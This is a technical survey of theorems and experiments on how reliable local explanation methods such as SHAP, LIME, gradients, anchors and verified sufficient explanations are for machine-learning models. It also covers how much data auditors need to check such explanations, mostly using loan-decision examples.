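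However, the radius within which approval is guaranteed depends on β, which the applicant cannot learn from her explanation. The curvature of the wiggly line above reaches 10,000. If β were that large, the same score and gradient would guarantee approval only within a radius of about 0.01, and few real applicants may be that close to her.

If nobody can limit the curvature of the whole model, the lender could still guarantee a limit near one applicant. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a number δ, such that the explanations of any two inputs within that radius differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. For gradient explanations, this limits the model's curvature within the radius. They prove that locally stable gradient explanations are informative for any differentiable model with limited steepness.

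*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) extends the idea to counterfactuals and SHAP. Suppose the lender can state that, for everyone in some region around the applicant, the SHAP value of each feature j is within εⱼ of hers. SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, so no output in that region can differ from hers by more than the sum of the εⱼ. If the model uses five features, each with a tolerance of 0.02, and she scores 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then everyone in the region scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would refuse them all.

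They propose giving people this information on an "explanation card". Their sample card advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, and says this advice holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. It also describes which similar applicants would get the same refusal and the same advice. The model was a decision tree, so they could read the region directly off its branches. Their SHAP card for heart patients rests on weaker evidence, because its range comes from a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, while the theorem requires a limit that holds for everyone in the region.

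### When feature attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user who sees how much a feature contributed to an output can tell if raising that feature a little would raise or lower the output. Its main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

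Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "falling" when the output falls, and specificity is the chance of not answering "falling" when it rises, each taken for the worst-case model of its kind. Someone who tosses a coin scores 50% on both. Someone who always answers "falling" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The theorem states that however the user interprets the contributions,

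specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the user can guarantee nothing better than these guessers achieve.

The proof is easiest to see with one feature, where the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. The model's curve can rise or fall near the applicant. Either way, we can raise or lower it far from her until the average gives the SHAP value we want. A model that rises near her and one that falls near her can therefore both have a SHAP value of 0. The theorem requires a set of models flexible enough to bend like this, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

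Gradients are more reliable than SHAP for this question if the change is small enough, because they depend only on the model's behavior right next to the input. In the wiggly-line example, the change must be less than 0.002.

Some researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. A value near zero could instead mean that larger effects cancelled out.

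Local explanations can also fail when the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. These models are far too simple for their main theorem to apply, yet for a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can fail on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither LIME nor local Shapley values can reliably detect which features matter locally, even if the features are independent and the computations are exact.

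Switching to another popular method may not help much. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, gradients and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs instead. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ, and knows that the output changes by at most L per unit. Trying n random values of the feature never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

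1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model are enough for a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features at once. Knowing L would not have solved SHAP's problem, because their impossibility result also holds for models with limited steepness.

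### Are trained models really that complicated?

One objection is that nobody deploys an arbitrary function. Training tends to produce models with some regularity, and a bank would have little reason to use one whose output fluctuates erratically. Günther and colleagues' framework can accommodate this, because any fact about trained models can go into the definition of F once someone has established it. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues reply that an applicant cannot take a well-behaved model for granted.

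They give examples from standard methods. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict income from census data. A person could get a favourable prediction by working the suggested number of hours, then lose it by working more. They trained another on records of heart patients and compared one patient with the 50 most similar ones. Age had a positive SHAP value for some of these neighbours and a negative one for others, even among people of nearly the same age. These examples show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does.

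Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often explanations correctly indicate what happens to a model's output when one feature changes. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the results with the explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The networks were reasonably accurate, and those that recognised handwritten digits were 99% accurate.

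Each image test concerned a single pixel, but people usually look at whole highlighted areas, so the image results are weaker evidence against explanations than they sound. Explanations did better on data in tables. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were fairly simple, which would make gradients a better guide. That fits the theory, but they add that users cannot tell in advance whether a method will work for their task without knowing a lot about the model.

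Developers could also make models simpler. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be highly accurate. A gradient for such a model could come with a guaranteed radius if the developer has established a limit on the curvature. The radius would also need to be large enough to include the cases people care about.

### What the complexity measure leaves out

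"Not informative" has a narrower meaning in these theorems than in ordinary speech. If an anchor has a precision of 99%, a person picked at random from those it covers has a 99% chance of getting the stated decision, which is useful to know. Yet the anchor counts as non-informative if the model could be any decision tree. Rademacher complexity is calculated by fixing the sample first and then finding the best-fitting function, and a deep tree can always have its 1% of exceptions exactly where the sampled people are. SHAP values also give useful information, since subtracting their sum from the applicant's output gives the model's average output, but knowing this average doesn't reduce the complexity over deep trees. The negative theorems therefore rule out guarantees about particular neighbours, but leave open whether an explanation is evidence about typical ones.

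The measure also does not account for how plausible each function is. If smooth models are far more common than jagged ones, a gradient can still be evidence, as it was for the auditor in the loan example.

Conversely, any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small. A counterfactual that holds only under minuscule changes to the applicant's circumstances would qualify, though Günther and colleagues (2026) concede that most people would consider it useless. They say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation carries. They chose Rademacher complexity because it accounts for the data's distribution and because mathematicians can calculate or bound it for many kinds of function. Other choices are possible. AIhub's *a learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021), for example, describes work that relates how well simple local explanations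 approximate a model to how well the model generalises to new data.

Another objection is that a local explanation is only meant to explain one decision, so it is unfair to judge it by what it reveals about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods themselves examine the model at other inputs, and that it may be impossible to judge a method by isolated explanations. The objection has some merit for an applicant who only wants to understand her own refusal, but it does not help a regulator who wants to draw conclusions about other applicants.

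Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations suit auditing or high-risk uses, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanations are locally stable. A regulator may not want to take the developer's word for it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how many cases an outsider would need to check it.

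## How few cases an explanation covers, and how much data it takes to check

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a regulator or a group of applicants who distrust a lender and cannot see its model. They can pool the decisions and explanations that many applicants received and look for contradictions. If one applicant's explanation implies that a second applicant should have been refused, but the second got the loan, the explanation is wrong about at least one person. The number of applicants whose data they need depends mainly on how many people each explanation covers.

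### An explanation as a region and a rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat the explanation of an input x as a region R_x around x, paired with a simple rule g_x that should match the model f inside that region. An anchor fits this description directly because it states one decision for a range of cases. Gradients and LIME fit more loosely because they give a linear rule but may not state how large a neighbourhood it covers. SHAP does not fit because it is unclear which region or rule its numbers describe.

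The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule gives the wrong output:

L(x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x ]

The two invented lenders' models differ only in a small range of cases around an income of £31,000, where Model B approves people and Model A refuses them. Suppose both lenders tell the refused applicant on £30,000 that they refuse everyone with an income of £28,000 to £32,000 and debts of £23,000 to £27,000. The local loss of this explanation is zero for Model A and, if applicants are spread evenly over the region, about 2% for Model B.

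The explainability loss is the share of cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses:

L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

An average of the local losses would not show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few explanations. An average of 2% could mean that every explanation is wrong on 2% of its region, or that 4% of explanations are wrong on half of theirs. With a threshold of 10%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 4% in the second.

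Locality, written λ, is the smallest share of the data distribution that falls in the region of any one explanation:

λ = the minimum, over all x, of Pr[ x′ is in R_x ]

An explanation can always reach a local loss of zero if its region contains only the applicant, but it is then useless. If the region contains everybody, the rule has to be as complicated as the model.

### Why an auditor needs several cases in the same region

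The auditor in this framework must estimate the explainability loss from a random sample of cases, each with its output and explanation, and cannot choose which cases to see.

The auditor needs about 150 other applicants inside the region to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of Model B's exceptions, because the chance of finding none is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. Getting 150 such applicants takes a sample of about 15,000 if the region holds 1% of all applicants, or 150 million if it holds one in a million.

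Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing method can avoid this problem in general. Whatever method the auditor uses, there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The auditor is allowed a small error in both the threshold and the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two tolerances. If ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ.

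Combining weak evidence from many regions may not make up for having few cases in each, as a simplified version of the proof shows. Suppose that half of a lender's explanations have a local loss of 5% and the other half 15%, while all of a second lender's explanations have a local loss of 10%. If an explanation is bad when its local loss exceeds 8%, half of the first lender's explanations are bad and all of the second lender's are. But an auditor who can check only one case per region will find an error 10% of the time with either lender, however many regions the sample covers. Checking a second case in each region starts to help, because both cases will be errors 1.25% of the time with the first lender and 1% of the time with the second. The full proof uses longer lists of local losses, which match so closely that even checking several cases per region doesn't help.

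A matching upper bound shows that larger regions make auditing possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg split the sample into two groups and use the second group to check the explanations given to the first. They skip any explanation with too few cases in its region, and report what share of the rest have a local loss above γ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of cases this takes is on the order of

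1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the estimated share. This also grows as 1/λ.

The lower bound assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂², so with a tolerance of 1% it applies only to regions that can hold less than one case in 10,000. It is also a worst-case result, so some lender could defeat the auditor, but a typical lender might not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy explanations, since explanations can match the model and still mislead in other ways.

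### The three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an example with d features to show how small λ can get. The data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model labels the middle sphere negative and the other two positive. To explain the label of a point on the outer sphere, a linear method chooses a ball that contains the point and draws a flat boundary through that ball.

They prove that for data with d features, where d is at least 5, every such explanation either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in its ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. The coverage limit is one case in 81 for 5 features, one in 19,683 for 10, and about one in 1.16 billion for 20.

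A local explanation covers few cases because a flat boundary can separate two curved surfaces only over a patch small enough to look nearly flat, and in many dimensions such a patch covers very little of the surface. In d dimensions, shrinking a patch to a third of its width divides its area by about 3^(d−1), which is 9 on an ordinary sphere (d = 3) and 1.16 billion in 20 dimensions.

The model in this example is easy to describe, but the spheres almost touch. With 20 features, the radius of the outer sphere exceeds that of the middle one by less than a millionth, and the gap between the middle and inner spheres is far smaller. Few real decisions depend on differences that small, so although the example proves that coverage can fall sharply even for a simple model, it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

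### How small the regions are in practice

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect tiny regions for images too, though they don't measure them, because a saliency map often follows the outlines of one picture so closely that the linear rule behind it would hardly work for any other natural picture. For images, the anchor method defines its region by superimposing parts of the explained picture on other pictures, and the results look nothing like real photographs.

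They accept that anchors can be useful and auditable for tables with few features. So their conclusion that groups of users without access to the model can never audit explanations is too strong. Their own upper bound implies that a large enough group could do so if each explanation covered, say, 5% of applicants.

There is some evidence that one explanation can cover many cases. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generated hundreds of local explanations of a model and searched for a small set that could replace them. It measured coverage, the share of cases for which at least one explanation in the set comes close to the model's output. For many problems, as few as five explanations could emulate the model faithfully. This suggests that many trained models are much smoother than the worst case. However, the method matches each case to the explanation that best fits the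 model's output, so it requires that output first. To predict the decision on a new applicant, people would also need to know which of the five explanations applies.

Better accuracy may also require smaller regions. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), linear explanations became more accurate as their neighbourhoods shrank, except on the COMPAS reoffending data, where the model showed little local structure for any explanation to capture. The measured errors were smaller than the paper's theoretical bound, mostly because the bound allows for worst-case curvature that the tested models did not have.

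Locality is a pessimistic summary because it is a minimum. One applicant in unusual circumstances can bring λ close to zero even if everyone else's explanation covers thousands of people. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure, α, which is the largest number of cases one can pick so that none of them lies in another's region. The paper studies how much data it takes to estimate the average decision in the region around each case, which for an anchor amounts to checking how often its rule holds. The data needed grow at most roughly in proportion to α. The measure also limits how many cases can have small regions. For any share s, cases whose regions hold s of the data or less make up at most 2sα of all cases. If α is 50, for example, at most 1% of applicants can have regions that hold one applicant in 10,000 or fewer.

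In high-dimensional data, α can be very large or even infinite, because many small regions can fit side by side without overlapping. Bressan and colleagues therefore regard their theorem as further support for the negative result. They also prove that even an auditor who knows the model completely can need a lot of data, because how often a rule holds in its region also depends on who applies for loans. Their results cover anchors but not yet linear rules.

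### Do cases with the same explanation get the same output?

Another way to audit explanations is to compare the cases that share one. Suppose that a model labels a photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that the picture contains a zebra. Dasgupta and Frost propose two measures for such an explanation. Consistency is the share of photographs with the same explanation that get the same label. Sufficiency is the share of all photographs containing a zebra that get the same label, even if the explanation for some of them is a baobab tree:

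consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x ]

sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to x′ ]

For an anchor, sufficiency is simply one minus the local loss.

In an experiment with census data, the model predicted that a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing earned no more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction was the explanation for 2,364 people, including him, and they all got the same prediction. But the anchor applied to 7,438 people, and 389 of them got the opposite prediction. A stricter anchor applied to only 1,690 people and had 35 exceptions. No one could find these exceptions from the man's explanation alone, because that requires the model's outputs for the other people.

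Consistency in this sense can be perfect even when the lender treats similar applicants differently. Under Model B, the refused applicant on £30,000 and the approved neighbour on £31,000 would get different explanations, so their different outcomes would not reduce consistency. The neighbour would count as an exception when measuring sufficiency, provided that the explanation applies to people on £31,000 and the sample includes one.

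To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and Frost take each case in a random sample and find the other sampled cases that share its explanation, or to which its explanation applies. They calculate what share of those have the same output, and average the result over the sample. A case with no companions scores zero. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )²

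where p(π) is the share of cases with explanation π, and q(π) is the share of cases that count as its companions. The second term is large if many explanations are so rare that a sample is unlikely to contain any companions for them. In one experiment a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, so both measures were truly 100%. It still took 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach 90%.

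If every case has a unique explanation, more data will not help check the explanations. Dasgupta and Frost construct two explanation methods that produce identical explanations on every finite sample, although one is perfect on both measures and the other scores 50%. A milder version of this problem arose when they tested explanations for a film review classifier. Highlighting every word in a review is trivially sufficient, since only an identical review would contain the same words, but its estimated score was zero because no two reviews matched.

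SHAP has the same problem. Two people with exactly the same SHAP values must get the same output, because the values add up to the output minus a constant. In practice, hardly any two people have exactly the same values, and the estimated consistency on the census data was 2%. Rounding the values coarsely raised it to 95%, but left it at zero on a dataset of chess positions.

The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and Frost split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. Dasgupta and Frost suggest that an explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. An audit of explanations in one market may therefore not apply to another, even if the lender uses the same model in both.

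### Testing the decisions directly

All of these checks compare explanations with decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an examiner who can make that comparison should skip the explanations. Even checking that an explanation is related to the model requires running the model on chosen inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination or other problems, using a dataset of their choice.

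Bordt and colleagues' argument concerns adversarial settings, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, would rather not help the applicant contest the refusal. Using a common black-box model on a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even when both models had made the same decision. A bank could therefore pick an explanation that suits it without stating anything false.

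According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner with access to the source code and training data could confirm that the bank had run its explanation method properly, but still could not show that another reasonable method would have been more correct. They see more use for explanations in cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants to find the faults.

This argument is persuasive for questions about consistent treatment, since an examiner can run the model on two similar applicants. Choosing the inputs also removes much of the problem with small regions. The examiner can make up 150 applicants who fall in the right region instead of waiting for 150 million real ones, though the invented applicants need to resemble real ones for the result to mean much. The examiner still has to decide where to look, and explanations might help with that.

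*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows how much explanations can help an auditor under favourable conditions. The auditor wants to know whether a feature, such as postcode, ever affects the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, and needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that occurs in 1% of them. If the model is known to be linear, one strong counterfactual, meaning the closest input that gets a different decision, is enough. In a linear model, that input differs from the original in every feature that has any weight, so if the postcode is the same in both, it never affects any applicant's decision.

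Other explanations help less. An anchor can be truthful and still give the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, for example if it extends only away from the cut-off. But typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries in experiments by Yadav and colleagues, so explanations are not always redundant. These results depend on the auditor knowing the type of model and the lender answering truthfully.

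Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the lender. In *ExpProof* (2025), the lender commits to one model and then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from that model, using a version of LIME. The proof does not reveal the model. This works for neural networks and random forests, and it would prevent a lender from making explanations up. But a correctly computed LIME explanation can still be wrong about similar applicants.

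Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need access to more than decisions and explanations. They also mention explanations that come with a proof of correctness as a complement to their work. If a lender can prove that a rule holds throughout the region it covers, the auditor does not need to find other applicants in that region to check it.

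## Explanations that come with a guarantee over a region

The argument against inferring one decision from the explanation of another assumes that a local explanation describes the model at a single input. Some methods instead produce a rule that covers a whole set of inputs, backed by a proof or a statistical guarantee. People can then validly draw conclusions about other cases in that set from the explained case. How much this helps depends on how strong the guarantee is, which cases it covers and how hard it is to obtain.

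### Anchors

Anchors are if-then rules with a known error rate. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed them because LIME's users could not tell which other cases an explanation applied to. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in the review "This movie is not bad", a reader may wrongly expect "not" to have a positive weight in other reviews. The anchor for this review is the narrower rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model almost always predicts a positive review.

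Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x. Both depend on a distribution D of altered inputs z:

precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ]

coverage(A) = Pr[ z satisfies A ]

For tables of data, the method creates altered inputs by keeping the features named in the rule and filling in the others from real records. It then looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that satisfy

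Pr[ precision(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 95% and δ to 5%, so the rule's precision should be at least 95%, with at least 95% confidence.

The search starts with an empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it runs the model on altered inputs to estimate the precision of each candidate rule, and uses most of these runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It extends the ten most precise candidates and returns the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The search always finds a rule, because one that repeats every feature of the input qualifies, but such a rule covers almost no other cases.

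In one experiment, the model predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. The anchors averaged 94.8% precision on held-out cases and 4.8% coverage. If a model makes a million decisions, an anchor with 95% precision and 5% coverage applies to 50,000 of them, and in 2,500 of those the model's decision differs from the anchor's prediction. The anchor provides no information about the other 950,000.

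The 2,500 exceptions could all come from one group. If 5% of the people covered were born abroad, the model could decide every one of their cases differently and the anchor would still have 95% precision. The rule would not mention country of birth, so reading it would not reveal the pattern.

A stricter threshold allows fewer exceptions but requires more runs of the model. If n random cases contain no exceptions, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the exception rate is below about 3/n. The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 runs without an exception to establish 99.9% precision at that confidence, and even then 50 of the 50,000 decisions could be exceptions. Sampling cannot establish 100% precision over a continuous range of inputs.

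Coverage averaged 28.6% for a simple model of loan defaults, but only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted rearrest. In one experiment, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the test cases. Cases near the model's cut-off need very specific rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model classed as a high earner with a probability of just 57%. His anchor had nine conditions, and his record contained only 12 features. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide numerical features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. A rule that covers incomes up to £32,000 provides no guarantee for someone who earns £32,100.

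The formal guarantee applies to the altered inputs, which may differ from the cases the model is used on. But anchors were also precise on real records. Across three datasets and three types of model, their average precision on held-out cases was between 93% and 100%. When Ribeiro and colleagues instead applied each LIME explanation to every held-out case, it predicted the model's output correctly only 66% to 81% of the time.

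### Sufficient explanations

A proof can rule out the rare exceptions that sampling misses. A sufficient explanation is a set S of features which, held fixed, keeps the model's output the same however the other features vary within stated limits. Formally, if x_S are the fixed values and z supplies the rest,

f(x_S; z) gives the same decision as f(x), for every z within a distance ε of x

Researchers prove this with a neural-network verifier. This software takes a network and a range of inputs, and tries either to prove that the decision is the same throughout the range or to find an input that changes it. Sometimes it runs out of time before doing either.

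Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate the proof with a small network that has three features and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network chooses class 2. If the first feature can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed, one unit in the network, which computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, ranges from 3 to 5. Carrying such ranges through the network shows that class 1 scores between 15 and 22, and class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the network chooses class 2 for every value of the first feature from 0 to 1.

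The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time:

1. Free one more feature, along with those already free, and query the verifier.
2. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, leave the feature free.
3. If it finds an input that changes the decision, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat for the next feature.

The features still fixed when the algorithm finishes form a minimal sufficient explanation, meaning that freeing any one of them would break the guarantee.

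This method can distinguish the two invented lenders, whose gradients were identical. Suppose income and debts can each vary by up to £4,000 from those of the refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £25,000. Under Model A, changing only her income gives a score of at most 34 − 25 − 10 = −1, which is still a refusal, so income stays free. If her debts can vary too, the score can reach 34 − 21 − 10 = 3, which is an approval, so debts must stay fixed. The lender can therefore guarantee that it refuses everyone who owes £25,000 and earns between £26,000 and £34,000. Under Model B, the verifier's first query finds the approved neighbour on £31,000, so income must stay fixed and the lender cannot give the same explanation.

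If Model A's lender gives this explanation, the neighbour on £31,000 knows for certain that she would be refused too. But the guarantee covers only people who owe exactly £25,000, so it excludes someone who earns £31,000 and owes £25,100. When features are continuous, hardly any real cases will match the fixed values exactly, so these explanations can have a locality close to zero. The explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the features. If the algorithm had started with debts under Model A, it would have fixed income instead.

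### What the proofs cost

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The algorithm also needs a query for every feature, and an image may have thousands of features.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running the queries on a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and keep track of the resulting error, so that the smaller network's range of outputs always contains the original's. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the verifier finds an input that changes the smaller network's decision, the algorithm tries that input on the original network. If the decision changes there too, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again.

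This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. When Bassan and colleagues limited the time for each digit to 100 seconds, their explanations fixed an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the usual algorithm.

They also checked whether anchors were sufficient explanations. Finding an anchor took about a second or less, but only 25% of the anchors for digits, 17% of those for traffic signs and 3% of those for a standard set of small photographs were sufficient. Most of these anchors therefore had exceptions, which the anchors' own guarantee allows.

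On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example from a breast cancer classifier with nine features. The verifier proved that the first five could vary together without changing the prediction, found that the prediction could change if the sixth also varied, and ran out of time on the seventh. Earlier algorithms would fix the seventh feature and present it as part of the explanation, even though it might not matter. De Palma and colleagues label such features "unknown" and let them vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the prediction. The final guarantee remains valid because it still holds the unknown features fixed.

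They also save time by testing features in batches and reusing work from earlier queries. The table gives their average results for small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each.

| Network | Non-linear units | Parameters | Allowed change in free pixels | Pixels fixed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | 100 | 157,000 | 0.8% | 204 | 14 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 218,000 | 3.1% | 462 | 19 minutes |
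| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 6.3% | 733 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

The results for the largest network come from only three images, and 266 of the 733 fixed pixels were unknown. On the same images, computing explanations under the older definition took about seven hours per image and didn't establish that any of the fixed pixels mattered.

The explanation for the largest network guarantees the label only if 733 pixels keep their exact values and the other 291 change in brightness by at most 6.3% of the full range. Another photograph of the same object would almost never meet these conditions, so in practice the guarantee covers only small changes to one photograph.

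### Why some global guarantees are easier to compute

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that guarantees about a whole model can be easier to compute than guarantees about one decision when the guarantees allow exceptions.

They call a set of features S a local δ-sufficient reason for x if

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on S ] ≥ δ

where z is drawn from the data. For a global δ-sufficient reason, the average of this probability over all inputs x must be at least δ.

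In the local version, fixing more features can weaken the guarantee. Suppose ten applicants rent their homes, and the lender refuses nine of them. For one of those nine, fixing "rents" gives a 90% probability of refusal, counting the applicant herself. If her occupation is also fixed, and the only other renter who shares it is the one who was approved, the probability falls to 50%.

An algorithm that frees one feature at a time can therefore get stuck, because freeing any single feature might push the probability below δ even though freeing several at once would keep it above δ. Checking every combination would take exponential time.

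Fixing more features cannot lower the global average. With only "rents" fixed, nine applicants have a probability of 90% and one has 10%, which averages 82%. If eight of the nine share one occupation and the remaining two applicants share another, also fixing occupation gives the eight a probability of 100% and the two 50%, which averages 90%. Freeing one feature at a time therefore works for the global version, and always ends with a set from which no feature can be removed.

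Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees. When the features are independent, finding a minimal local reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, while finding a global one takes polynomial time.

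The global guarantee is easier to compute partly because it is weaker for each person. In the example, the average probability is 90%, although it is only 50% for two of the ten applicants. A regulator may find the average useful, but those two applicants could not rely on it. A global guarantee without exceptions requires an explanation that includes every feature that ever affects a decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that this is often nearly all the features.

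### Trust regions

Another approach is to take an existing explanation, such as LIME's, and measure how far from the explained case it holds. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an input x₀ in which the explanation stays accurate. If g is the model and e is the explanation of x₀ applied to other inputs, they want the largest half-width w such that

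1 − |g(x) − e(x)| ≥ θ, for every x whose features all lie within w of those of x₀

The left-hand side is the explanation's fidelity at x. In their main experiments θ was 0.75, so for outputs between 0 and 1 the explanation could be off by up to 0.25.

The algorithm only needs to run the model. It samples inputs from a box and checks whether the explanation meets the fidelity threshold on each. If it does on all of them, the algorithm tries a bigger box. If it fails on any, the algorithm tries a size between that box and the last successful one. The simplest version samples evenly. Another focuses on the areas where fidelity is lowest, which works better when there are many features.

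The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose the lowest fidelity in a box is at least ε below the threshold, and p is the share of the sampled area where fidelity is within ε of that lowest value. With Q evenly spread samples, the chance of wrongly accepting the box is at most

exp(−Q · p)

This method would probably find the hidden approvals in Model B. The rule "score = income − debt − 10" is exactly right for the refused applicant, and it is off by more than four points only within about £320 of the centre of the bump. If four points is the allowed error, that area is about 0.32% of a box extending £5,000 in each direction from the applicant, so 1,000 samples would all miss it only about 4% of the time. LIME's fitted line hardly moved because LIME averages the errors, whereas the trust region depends on the worst error in the sample. The search would then shrink the box to a half-width of about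 £680, which leaves out the worst part of the bump.

Exceptions that depend on more features are much harder to find. If an exception occurs only when each of five features falls in a particular tenth of its range, it occupies one part in 100,000 of the box, and 10,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time. Because p is unknown in advance, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, but this cannot reveal a problem in an area that no sample reached.

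The boxes also shrink as features are added. In one experiment, the model's slope was 1 in every feature and the explanation's was 0.75. The error is 0.25 times the sum of the changes in the features, so with d features it can reach the limit of 0.25 when each changes by 1/d. The largest valid half-width was therefore 1 with one feature, 0.1 with ten and 0.0001 with 10,000. If cases were spread evenly between −2 and 2 on each of ten features, the box would contain about one in ten trillion of them.

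The search usually came close to the right answer, but it sometimes returned boxes that were too large. With ten features and up to 10,000 queries per box, one version returned an average half-width of 0.117, when the true limit was 0.1.

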